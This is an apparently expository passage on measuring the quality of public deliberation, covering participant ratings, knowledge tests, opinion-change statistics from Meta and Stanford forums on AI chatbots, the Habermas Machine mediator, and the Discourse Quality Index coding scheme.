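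Var(after) = Var(before) + Var(change) + 2 × Cov(before, change)

A group converges only if the covariance between people's starting positions and their changes is negative enough to outweigh the variance of the changes, so we can't tell from that variance alone whether a group converged. The variance also rose with groups' average extraversion and conscientiousness, so members' temperaments may explain some of its link with self-rated deliberation.

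Even if the groups did converge, some members may simply have given in. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that different kinds of convergence can look the same in the distribution of opinions. *Deliberative Distortions* describes a widespread worry that discussion moves people away from the views they would hold if they had unlimited information and thought, for example towards the views of more advantaged members.

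One of Mannarini and Fedi's juries met to consider a planned biomass plant in a small Tuscan town. Beforehand, fewer than half its members opposed the plant and 38% had no definite opinion. By the end, almost all of them opposed it. These jurors also reported more domination by other members than the other two juries did, averaging 10.94 on a scale from 3 to 15, compared with 8.42 and 9.34. They had met for six days, three times as long as the other juries, and may have had good reasons to reject the plant. But an evaluator who took convergence as the sign of good deliberation would have ranked this jury highly and missed the domination its members reported.

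### Different standards and missing answers

People tend to give answers that make them look good or please the person asking. One of the Citizens' Initiative Review questions was how often participants had carefully considered views different from their own, and few will answer "never" after being told for four days that this is the point of the exercise. Mixing in questions where a high score indicates a problem, as Knobloch and Gastil did when they asked about trouble following the discussion, helps to catch people who tick the same end of every scale, but not people who sincerely but wrongly believe they were open-minded.

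Ratings also depend on what people are used to. *Deliberation and Diversity* (Abdel-Monem, Bingham and colleagues, 2010) studied people whom organisers had placed in racially and ethnically mixed discussion groups in Omaha, Nebraska. A hundred of them answered a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed 20. Participants of colour rated the quality of the discussion more highly than white participants did. Knobloch and Gastil attribute this to participants of colour more readily comparing the discussion with other settings, where they had fewer chances to be heard.

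So equal scores don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a facilitator gives one participant three minutes to speak and another six. The first is used to meetings where nobody listens to her, and gives the discussion a five. The second usually chairs meetings, and gives it a four. An organiser who looked only at the scores would conclude that the discussion had been slightly unfair to the second. The same problem arises when a company compares ratings from countries where people may have very different experience of public meetings.

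Some participants leave before they are asked to rate the process. According to ParticipateDB, more than 300 Australians signed up for the Online Parliament, and a little over 100 were active throughout. Suppose that 300 people join a consultation, 100 stay to the end, and 90 of those say they are satisfied. The organiser can truthfully report 90% satisfaction among those who finished, but the figure for everyone who joined could be anywhere from 30%, if all the dropouts were dissatisfied, to 97%, if they were all satisfied. Boredom and frustration are common reasons for leaving, so it would be unwise to assume that the dropouts were as satisfied as those who stayed.

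The problem can affect short events too. Mannarini and Fedi gave questionnaires to all 114 members of their three juries, but the statistics for their comparison of domination imply that it includes only 71. A juror who felt pushed aside might have been especially keen to say so, or might have gone home without filling in the form. The Citizens' Initiative Review research had a response rate of over 98%, which is one of its strengths.

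### What a contented group can miss

Even complete and honest ratings can't reveal a fact that never came up. Psychologists have studied this problem with "hidden profile" experiments, in which all members of a group receive some of the same facts and each member also receives facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a bad option, and the group can see that another option is better only if members pool everything they know. Knobloch and Gastil summarise the findings by saying that groups sometimes rely too heavily on what everybody already knows, members hold back relevant information, and the group can then choose badly.

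In an invented example, four people have to decide what a chatbot should do when a user asks for the usual dose of a common medicine. It can refuse and refer the user to a doctor, or give the dose printed on the packet with a warning. All four people know three facts in favour of refusing: safe doses vary between people, chatbots make mistakes, and users may lie about their age. They also all know one fact in favour of answering, which is that the information is already on the packet.

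Each person knows one more fact in favour of answering. A carer knows that many older patients can't read the small print. A nurse knows that people who get no answer often guess. A villager knows that the nearest pharmacy is an hour away, and a former helpline volunteer knows that callers who are turned away rarely try anyone else.

| | Facts for refusing | Facts for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all four people | 3 | 1 |
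| Known to only one person | 0 | 4 |
| What each person can see before the discussion | 3 | 2 |
| What the group knows in total | 3 | 5 |

If every fact carries equal weight, each person starts out in favour of refusing, although the group's combined knowledge supports answering. Discussion may not fix this, because shared facts have more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. On average, the group will hear 2.3 facts for refusing and 2.0 for answering, so the discussion will tend to confirm what everyone thought at the start.

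The meeting would probably be pleasant. Everybody agrees, nobody interrupts, and they finish early. All four could honestly give top marks for respect, weighing arguments and having learned enough. The nurse might remember her fact on the way home and think it had not been worth raising, since the others seemed so sure.

Knobloch and Gastil give reasons to think a well-run panel would do better than this. Laboratory groups work under tight time limits and often have little motivation, whereas organisers of public deliberation choose diverse members, train them, and give them evidence to consult. Even researchers who work on hidden profiles have accepted that their results may not apply outside the laboratory. Knobloch and Gastil add that participants in such panels may therefore judge their own discussion better than members of other groups do.

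These precautions work best for facts that the organisers already have. A briefing paper can cover the risk of error in a chatbot's answers, but its writers may not know what happens in the carer's kitchen. Organisers ask the public partly to learn such things, which are the kind of information that only one person has.

Mannarini and Fedi's juries suggest that participants can be happy with a discussion that produces little of this sort. The researchers transcribed 2,133 turns of conversation and recorded, among other things, whether a speaker offered a new proposal or a new way of looking at the issue. Some jurors spoke only once in a session, when the average was about six times, yet jurors saw the process as fair. The researchers concluded that the juries had not helped their members generate new collective knowledge, which the jurors' fairness ratings would not have shown.

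### The Habermas Machine

Some AI researchers have used participants' approval both to build a mediator and to judge it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss one such mediator, the Habermas Machine. Several of them helped develop it at Google DeepMind, and it first appeared in a 2024 study. It is designed to write a statement that people with different opinions can all support. Up to five people take part at a time, and one question takes about 15 minutes.

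Each participant first writes a short paragraph, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, such as 32. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and participants vote again. They never talk to one another directly.

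The developers trained the system with 2,110 people in the UK. Participants endorsed its statements more than statements by human mediators, who took several minutes to do what the system did in seconds. They also preferred the revised statements to the originals, and groups were less divided afterwards. In surveys, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result, almost never felt unwanted pressure, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints.

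This is good evidence that the system can find wording people will accept, which is useful when a group needs a common text. Participants are also the right people to judge whether a statement represents them. Because they don't face one another, they may be more candid than members of an in-person panel.

Participants' approval is weaker evidence of reasoning. The developers trained the model that predicts rankings on participants' rankings, and the drafting model on statements participants had rated highly. A system trained this way should win approval whether or not participants have thought about the issue. Someone may endorse a statement because it answers her objection, or because it is vague enough to offend nobody. Tessler and colleagues warn that, with much larger groups, aiming for endorsement might produce short, bland statements of little substance. Some principles in Anthropic's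 public constitution had the same weakness.

The reduced division is ambiguous for the same reason as the convergence in face-to-face groups. Participants' reports of learning could reflect a halo effect, just as the answers in Oregon could.

The system may have one advantage with hidden profiles. Since everyone writes before seeing the others' opinions, the nurse might include her fact about people who guess their dose, and the drafting model would receive it. But the system picks the drafts it predicts participants will like most. If all four people already favour refusing, a draft that raises an awkward fact could easily lose to one that confirms their view.

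Tessler and colleagues do not treat approval as a full measure of deliberative quality. In their account, quality also depends on the process, such as whether people give reasons, on the outcome, such as whether a group's opinions are consistent with one another, and on trustworthy information. They acknowledge that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of information and prioritised combining opinions fairly over evaluating their substance. They suggest that an AI assistant could give participants facts from a balanced, vetted collection or help them check one another's claims. Testing such an assistant would require a measure other than approval, because people can be just as pleased with a wrong answer as with a right one.

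## Do knowledge tests and changes of opinion show that participants were informed?

Organisers can test participants' knowledge instead of asking them whether they learned anything. They can also survey participants' opinions before and after a discussion to see whether it changed them. The Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, does both. Meta used it in October 2023 for a Community Forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' test scores and ratings, along with the opinions of a control group that did not take part.

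### How a Deliberative Poll works

The polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they were interested in an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put the other 1,502 in a control group that would only answer two surveys. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which gave background and arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups and wrote questions for experts, who answered them in plenary sessions. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had been quiet. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

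The control group matters because opinions drift even when nobody deliberates. People read the news between surveys, and answering a questionnaire can start them thinking. Researchers remove this drift with a calculation called difference-in-differences:

Effect of the forum = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even if the person doesn't know. Americans rated it on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

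| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.96 |
| Controls | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |
| Effect of the forum | | | −0.59 |

Without the control group, the organisers would have attributed a change of almost one point to the forum, even though people who stayed at home changed by more than a third as much.

Participants in the other three countries also turned against this proposal more than their controls did, by 0.46 to 1.15 points, although the German result was not statistically significant. Each country held its own deliberation with its own sample, so this agreement is a kind of replication, which is useful because two panels can't be assumed to reach the same conclusions. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* acknowledges that DeliberationBench, which compares chatbots' influence on opinions with the effects of Deliberative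 Polls, relies on the assumption that a different random sample would not have changed its mind in dramatically different ways.

The calculation also assumes that participants would have drifted as much as the controls without the forum. Random assignment makes this plausible, but only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who don't.

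In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began. One was that people should be able to use a chatbot's help in their relationships without telling the other person. Participants' support fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04, while controls' support fell from 3.88 to 3.31. Subtracting the controls' change from the participants' gives an effect of +0.45, so the forum appears to have made participants more tolerant of secret help, even though their support for it fell. The controls may have started high by chance and then fallen back.

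Chang and colleagues made 144 comparisons of this kind, 36 in each country, and 30 were statistically significant. If the forum had no effect, we would expect about seven to be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The forum clearly changed some opinions, but the evidence is weaker for the US, where four comparisons were significant and we would expect about two by chance.

### Five questions about chatbots

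Both surveys included five knowledge questions, and the briefing materials contained all the answers. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered correctly before and after the forum.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
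| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

The average American participant answered 2.0 out of five questions correctly before the forum and 2.5 after it, while the average Brazilian went from 1.5 to 1.7. The biggest gain in every country was on hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. But half of the American participants still couldn't say what the word meant, and only about a quarter knew what kind of data the models learn from.

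Participants in all four countries rated the event at about 8 out of 10 or higher. Brazilians gave the highest ratings but had the smallest gains in knowledge. An organiser who had only the ratings would have judged the event most successful in Brazil. However, people in different countries may use rating scales differently, and four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

Meta and Stanford found a similar gap between ratings and knowledge in November 2025, at a forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 87% of the 319 US participants found the event valuable. The share who could define hallucinations rose from 38.4% to 55.0%, and the share who could describe "frontier AI" rose from 51.2% to 78.7%. The score on training data rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%, which could easily be due to chance. The lab concluded that the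 forum had clarified definitions but "did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works".

A score of 13% is lower than random guessing would produce on a four-option question. Many people may have shared the same wrong idea about training data, or the question may have been confusing. To find out, the organisers could publish how many people chose each wrong answer.

### What five questions can test

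A test based on the briefing shows whether participants learned what the organisers wanted them to know. This matters because someone who has never heard that chatbots make things up is poorly prepared to decide whether chatbots should give medical advice. A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is weaker evidence that participants were informed, because people can memorise a definition without being able to use it.

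None of the five questions was about what companies do with stored conversations, although the forum's largest effect in both Brazil and the US was on a proposal about this. A question more relevant to the decision might be whether a model trained on a user's chat history loses what it learned if she later deletes that history. Someone who wrongly answers yes may think that a delete button protects users more than it does.

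Like participants' ratings, the knowledge test can't show whether the briefing left out an important risk. It also doesn't measure what participants learned from one another.

Guessing makes small gains hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues found that, on questions with a single right answer, gains in knowledge came with fewer "don't know" answers. They suggest that participants were learning new facts rather than correcting false beliefs. But if a question has four options and 20% of participants switch from "don't know" to a random guess, the score rises by five points without anyone learning anything, which is about the size of the American gain on training data (4.9 points). Guessing is much less likely to explain the 15.6-point gain on hallucinations, because 62% of participants would have had to switch.

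Chang and colleagues report knowledge scores only for participants, so the scores can't be compared with those of a control group. Some of the gain in scores may have come from taking the test twice, since someone who couldn't define "hallucination" on the first test may have looked it up before the second.

### The briefing and the discussion

Even with knowledge scores for the controls, it would be impossible to tell what participants had learned from the discussion. The controls received no briefing and joined no discussion, so a comparison with them measures the combined effect of the reading, videos, small groups and expert panels, as well as anything participants did because they had signed up. Many seem to have tried a chatbot for themselves, since the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys.

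If support for a proposal falls by one point more among participants than among controls, that difference doesn't show whether the exchange of reasons had any effect. Participants might have changed their minds while reading the briefing at home, then spent the weekend confirming their new view. Or they might have ignored the briefing and been persuaded by somebody in their group.

Organisers could separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussions and expert panels by randomly choosing a third group to receive only the briefing. If support fell by 0.7 points in this group and by one point among full participants, the discussions and panels would account for the other 0.3. This comparison would also be useful to a company with a limited budget, because sending out a briefing is much cheaper than running a weekend of discussions.

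Comparing participants who used the briefing with those who didn't is not enough to show that the briefing informed them. At the wearables forum, 56.5% of US participants used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing materials. They may have learned more than the others, but they may also have been more interested from the start.

### Warmer feelings about AI

After the 2023 forum, more people in every country thought that AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the US, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and by just over four points in Brazil and Germany. Views also became more positive in all five countries where Meta held a forum in 2024, and among Americans at the wearables forum, where the share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. This pattern could be a sign of learning, but it could also come from how the forums framed the subject, since Meta makes chatbots and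 AI glasses.

Some evidence suggests that participants learned. They tried chatbots and may have found them useful, but they also became more critical in some respects. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the US, and participants turned against the secret use of past conversations. An event that worked purely as an advertisement would be unlikely to have these effects.

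But a briefing can be fair about every proposal and still assume that companies will keep offering the product. The 2023 forum made this assumption when it asked which principles should guide chatbots. After a weekend of imagining chatbots that cite their sources and ask permission, participants may feel better about chatbots in general, including ones that do neither. Meta also chose the countries, although Stanford directed the design and outside advisers vetted the materials.

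Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the proposals but not on this general question, so some of the increase may have happened without the deliberation. To test for framing, organisers could give randomly chosen groups a briefing that starts with the case for not using chatbots at all. If views of AI improved as much in these groups as in the others, framing would be a less likely explanation.

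### Why people change their minds

A change of opinion, like convergence, can come from good reasons or from social pressure, and the answers on the second survey would look the same either way. For example, one participant might turn against an AI's use of past conversations after hearing what a data breach could reveal, and another because everyone else in the group seems to dislike the idea.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that when like-minded people deliberate, they tend to end up with more extreme versions of the views they started with, which is known as group polarisation. If six people all lean towards a proposal, each may hear several new arguments for it and none against. All six could respond sensibly to what they hear and still end up overconfident. Deliberative Polls try to prevent this by assigning people to groups at random and giving them arguments on both sides. *Beyond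 Polarization* cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, of which about half found that polarisation increased and about half found that it decreased.

The same study, published in January 2026, proposes a different measure called opinion mixing. It measures whether the order of people's opinions changes, which an average or a measure of spread can't show. In this invented example, four people rate a proposal before a discussion, and the last two columns give two possible results.

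| | Before | After, same order | After, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 5 |

In both cases the group's final scores are 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the average and the spread are identical. In one case, Ana, Ben and Dev moved towards the middle and Carla did not change her score, as might happen if people were simply trying to fit in. In the other, Ana ended up more supportive than Dev, who had supported the proposal most at the start.

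The researchers measure mixing with Kendall's τ (tau), which looks at every possible pair of people:

τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

The group that keeps its order has a τ of 1. In the mixed group, three of the six pairs swap order, so τ is 0. Lower values mean more mixing.

In Meta's 2023 forum, participants mixed more than controls, who only filled in two surveys, on 41 of 44 questions. In an earlier Meta forum on the metaverse, with more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries, the same was true on 69 of 71 questions. The effect is consistent but small. The median τ in 2023 was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, so about 34% of pairs swapped places among participants and 31% among controls.

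The researchers suggest that mixing reflects reconsideration. It may, but careless answering would also produce mixing. If everyone filled in the second survey at random, τ would be close to 0, which would look like a great deal of reconsideration. Participants took their second survey after a long event, so tiredness could account for some of the difference.

The controls' results are another reason to distrust convergence as a sign of good deliberation. In 2023, their opinions moved closer together on 43 of the 44 questions, although they had discussed nothing. In the metaverse forum, participants moved further apart on 28 of 71 questions, while the controls did so on only two.

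### Linking what people said to how they changed

The researchers looked for the causes of opinion change in *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event in which 617 people at 38 US colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president. Language models scored 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups on whether each one supported the proposal, justified its point with examples or anecdotes, and added anything new. The researchers then compared each group's average scores with the average change in its members' opinions.

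Groups that spoke more favourably about a proposal moved towards it. An extra point of support, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of 1.60 points on the 0–10 opinion scale. The link was stronger when people justified what they said. In groups that scored one point above average for justification, on a five-point scale, the same extra support went with a shift of about 2.07 points. Novelty did not clearly strengthen the link, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect almost as large as that of justification.

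The greater effect of justified statements is better evidence of reasoning than a change in the average, because conformity alone would not obviously produce it. But the justification score counts examples and anecdotes, and a vivid story can persuade people even if it is misleading or unusual. Coding support also involves some judgement. When four graduate students labelled 40 statements as supportive, neutral or opposed, they all agreed on only 15. When each student's labels were compared with the average of the other three, the language model's labels were usually at least as close to that average as the student's were.

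The researchers warn that their results don't prove cause and effect, because participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. To check this, the researchers looked at people who had said nothing about a given proposal. These people also moved towards the view their group expressed, by 1.19 points for each extra point of support, and the link was again stronger when the speakers gave justifications. The organisers had assigned people to groups at random, so it is hard to see why the briefing alone would have moved silent members in the same direction as the speakers around them. What they heard probably influenced them, though some may have been persuaded while others only went along with the group.

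### Opinions that don't change

Opinion change is also a poor test because good deliberation can leave opinions unchanged. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are still considered judgments, since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable, but it assumes that participants listened to the counterarguments.

American participants' average support for letting people use a chatbot's help in their relationships, if the other person knows, was 5.91 before the forum and 5.92 after it. Participants may have thought hard and kept their views, they may have paid no attention, or some may have become more favourable while others became less so. Comparing each person's two answers would reveal changes that cancelled out, but it wouldn't show whether someone who answered 8 both times had thought about the question.

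One way to tell them apart would be to ask people, before and after the forum, for the best argument against their own view. If a woman who strongly favours disclosure can explain afterwards why a shy person might want to keep a chatbot's help private, she has learned something about the issue, even if her score hasn't changed.

The average also leaves out people who form an opinion for the first time. In the 2023 forum, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed among controls. The participants who formed an opinion may have worked out what they thought, or they may have felt they ought to have a view after a weekend on the subject. The opinion-mixing study excludes them because it requires a score from both surveys.

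### What later forums published

In November 2025, Stanford ran an Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the US and India, discussed AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses, but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

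Neither this announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports knowledge scores, participant ratings or comparisons with a control group. Both conclude that the public needs a better understanding of AI agents, so the missing knowledge scores matter more. People who would let an agent handle their money if they could approve each payment may not have considered that they might read the requests less carefully after approving many of them. Stanford offers a full briefing on request and has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies.

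The report on the wearables forum, published in June 2026, is much more informative. It includes the knowledge scores and some less flattering feedback, such as 20% of US participants agreeing that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions. But it compares participants with controls only before the event. US participants' support for glasses with automatic control over when they record fell from 3.12 to 2.35 out of 10, and the report does not give the controls' change over the same period. In 2023, more than a third of the change in US participants' views on past conversations also appeared among the controls, so the forum may not have caused all of this fall.

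## How is a discussion transcript scored, and do the scores track good reasoning?

Surveys before and after a forum can show that people learned something or changed their minds, but not what they said to one another in between. If the organisers recorded the discussion, researchers can transcribe it, divide it into speeches and have trained readers, called coders, score each one. The most widely used scheme is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues set out in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) and illustrated with a parliamentary debate.

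### From Habermas to a score sheet

The index is based on the discourse ethics of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including any bad side effects they can foresee. People have to reach this acceptance by giving and criticising reasons, without anyone imposing it on them.

Steenbergen and colleagues take six requirements from this theory. Everyone should be free to take part, and speakers should justify their claims, consider the common good, respect others, try to reach agreement and mean what they say. The researchers left sincerity out of the index because coders would have to guess what a speaker really wanted.

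Coders treat each turn at speaking as a separate speech, even an interruption. They score the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, but not clarifying questions or remarks unrelated to the debate.

| Category | Scores |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker objects to an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech short; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
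| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete link between demand and reason; 3: two or more complete links |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups; 1: neither group interests nor the common good; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: no explicit statement either way; 2: at least one positive statement |
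| Respect for other people's demands | The same three levels |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs in another debate; 2: offers a compromise that fits the current one |

A speech can get more than one score for content, since a speaker may appeal both to a group's interests and to the common good. A single positive remark about a group earns full marks on respect, whatever else the speaker says about it. Steenbergen and colleagues considered weighing positive remarks against negative ones, but found that coders could struggle to agree on the balance.

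The score for level of justification depends on an argument's form. In the debate that Steenbergen and colleagues coded, one MP argued that taxing husbands and wives separately gives abused women the courage to leave home. The coders gave this a 2 because it linked the policy to a benefit. They didn't have to decide whether the policy has that effect.

### Two speeches about political messages

Suppose a panel is discussing whether a chatbot may write political messages tailored to one voter, and somebody has proposed a ban. The first of two invented speakers is used to meetings:

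"I have great respect for the case for a ban, but we should allow these messages. Tailoring makes politics more relevant to people, so more of them will take part, which is good for society as a whole. It also gives voters more information, so they can choose more freely. As a compromise, let's allow tailored messages as long as people use them responsibly."

The second speaker is not:

"No, ban it. My mum got one. It knew about her fall, and it said the other lot would shut her clinic, which they weren't going to. She hardly slept. And she never showed anybody, I only found it after the election, so who was going to put her right?"

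| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 3 | 1 |
| Content of justification | 2a | 1 |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for demands | 2 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 3 | 0 |
| Constructive politics | 2 | 0 |

The first speaker gets top marks in almost every category without offering any evidence, and saying "responsibly" doesn't help the panel write a rule. The second speaker raises a problem that a briefing might well leave out. A tailored message can use a lie to exploit someone's private fear, and nobody can correct the lie if only that person sees it. The panel could address this with a rule, such as requiring campaigns to publish every tailored message they send.

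Another coder might give the second speaker a higher score. Steenbergen and colleagues let coders count a link that the speaker leaves unstated if everyone in the debate would clearly have understood it. Coders could disagree about whether the mother's story is an obvious argument for a ban or only an illustration.

### How often coders agree

The simplest test of reliability is the percentage of scores on which two coders agree. But coders who scored at random would sometimes agree too, especially if they gave most speeches the same score. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

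κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders each call 90% of speeches respectful, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is only 0.44.

Steenbergen and colleagues tested their index on a February 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. Two of them separately coded its 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. But a third of these judgments were on items that never varied, since no speaker complained of an interruption, every speaker mentioned some group's interests, and none offered a compromise. The coders agreed on 87% of the remaining judgments.

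| Category | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 73.2% | 0.615 |
| Appeal to the common good | 87.5% | 0.775 |
| Second appeal to the common good | 96.4% | 0.837 |
| Respect for groups | 87.5% | 0.746 |
| Respect for demands | 89.3% | 0.844 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 89.3% | 0.559 |

The coders agreed equally often about demands and counterarguments, but κ is much lower for counterarguments. Few speeches had a counterargument to score, so the coders would have agreed by chance on about 76% of speeches, compared with about 31% for demands. Both coders found a counterargument to score in only five speeches. The debate therefore gives little evidence that coders can reliably score how people treat the other side's case, which is a central part of deliberation.

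These two coders had also helped to invent the index. In *Examining the 'Gold Standard'* (Gerber, 2013), three coders scored 80 speeches from Europolis, a Deliberative Poll of European citizens. They agreed on the level of justification 65% of the time, with a κ of 0.52. After the team had settled its disagreements and recoded the disputed speeches, a second test on 20 speeches gave a κ of 0.73. This shows that a team can learn to score alike, though a different team might settle on a different reading of the same rules.

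### Reasons, topics and listening

*Measuring Deliberation's Content* (Stromer-Galley, 2007) presents a scheme for coding discussions among ordinary citizens. Stromer-Galley tested it on transcripts from a 2004 experiment in which 568 Pittsburgh residents discussed what to do about schools with too few pupils. Her coders recorded whether participants gave reasons for their opinions, disagreed, took part equally, kept to the topic and engaged with one another, and which sources they cited.

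The DQI doesn't score disagreement, whereas Stromer-Galley treats it as a good sign because it exposes people to views that differ from their own. Her record of the sources participants cite would also help show whether they used the briefing, which knowledge tests leave open. If participants cite only their own experience, the organisers may have wasted their effort in writing the briefing.

The Pittsburgh groups gave reasons for their opinions fairly often, but not always on the subject they had come to discuss. A company that asked about political messages could likewise get an hour of well-argued talk about data protection. The transcript might score high on justification and still be of little use for writing a rule on political messages, though it might also show that the company had asked the wrong question.

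Engagement is harder to measure, because people can respond without listening. In the Commons debate, one MP answered an objection with "I hear what the hon. Lady says", and the coders gave the MP 2 out of 3 for respect towards counterarguments. The MP may have been thinking about the objection or waiting to continue her speech.

The political theorist Mary Scudder has tried to measure listening more directly. Her article *The Ideal of Uptake in Democratic Deliberation* defines uptake as the fair consideration of other people's arguments, stories and perspectives. Uptake differs from inclusion, because people may speak without anyone considering what they say, and from influence, because a listener can consider an argument fairly and still reject it.

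In *Measuring Democratic Listening*, Scudder proposes a Listening Quality Index that combines several existing and new measures, because each one misses something important when used alone. She arranges them in a lexical scale, meaning that a good result on a less important measure can't make up for a poor result on a more important one. A transcript can't show whether someone who said nothing was listening carefully, so evaluators would also need to ask participants what they had heard.

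### Who scored low at Europolis

Europolis brought 348 people from all 27 EU member states to Brussels for three days in May 2009. Gerber analysed what 13 of its 25 discussion groups said about immigration, using a revised index called the DQI 2. It dropped the scores for participation and constructive politics, and added scores for asking questions and telling stories. She added stories because critics of Habermas had argued that preferring formal argument favours people who already have the most influence.

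Gerber set a high standard for each feature and checked whether a speaker met it at least once, because people don't repeat a full argument every time they speak, even in a good conversation.

| Standard | Share of 943 speeches | Share of 180 speakers who met it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more complete justifications | 10.0% | 36.6% |
| Appeal to a good wider than one's own country's | 15.7% | 48.8% |
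| Explicit respect for another participant's argument | 18.6% | 55.0% |
| Positive or balanced remarks about migrants | 18.4% | 55.0% |
| A question | 12.7% | 40.0% |
| A story or personal experience | 32.9% | 70.6% |

About 10% of speakers met all six standards. Gerber also found that people who met the harder standards tended to meet the easier ones, as if all six reflected a single ability to deliberate. Storytelling fitted this pattern, so people who argued well also tended to tell stories.

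Part of the pattern may come from counting each person's best performance. If every speech has a 10% chance of containing two complete justifications, someone who speaks ten times has a 65% chance of meeting that standard at least once. Talkative people get more attempts at all six standards, so scores on the six would correlate even if the standards had nothing else in common. Gerber's quality scores correlated with how often people spoke, at 0.65. She concludes that the most skilled deliberators were also the most dominant speakers, but some of that correlation comes from counting best performances.

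Working-class participants scored lower than others, and the gap was concentrated among those from Central Eastern Europe, Spain and Portugal. No working-class participant from Central Eastern Europe offered two complete justifications in a single speech. Men and women scored about the same.

Gerber suggests that inexperience with European politics may explain part of the gap. She also cites sociologists who argue that working-class people often learn a way of speaking that is less like formal argument. If so, a low score may reflect how people talk more than how well they reason. The coders also read many speeches as translated by simultaneous interpreters, who could easily leave out a "because". Translation can't fully explain the gap, though, because other Central Eastern Europeans did not score clearly lower.

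A company that used such scores to weight people's input would therefore risk discounting people like the second speaker on the invented panel.

### Checking the scores against other evidence

The DQI's developers accept that coders can agree on the scores even if the scores don't measure deliberation. In *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009), Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues say they are encouraged because the scores vary with the conditions and consequences that theories of deliberation predict, but they don't claim to be certain.

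Bächtiger and Lindell provide a more direct check. In the 1990s, a Swiss parliamentary committee met behind closed doors to discuss a constitutional article on the country's languages. Independent coders identified four of its sessions as close to deliberative ideals. In those sessions, 68% of speeches contained at least two complete justifications, compared with 53% in the debate as a whole and 39% in a larger set of parliamentary debates. Explicit respect was also more common. This is evidence of criterion validity, although judges who share a theory of good deliberation may also overlook the same things.

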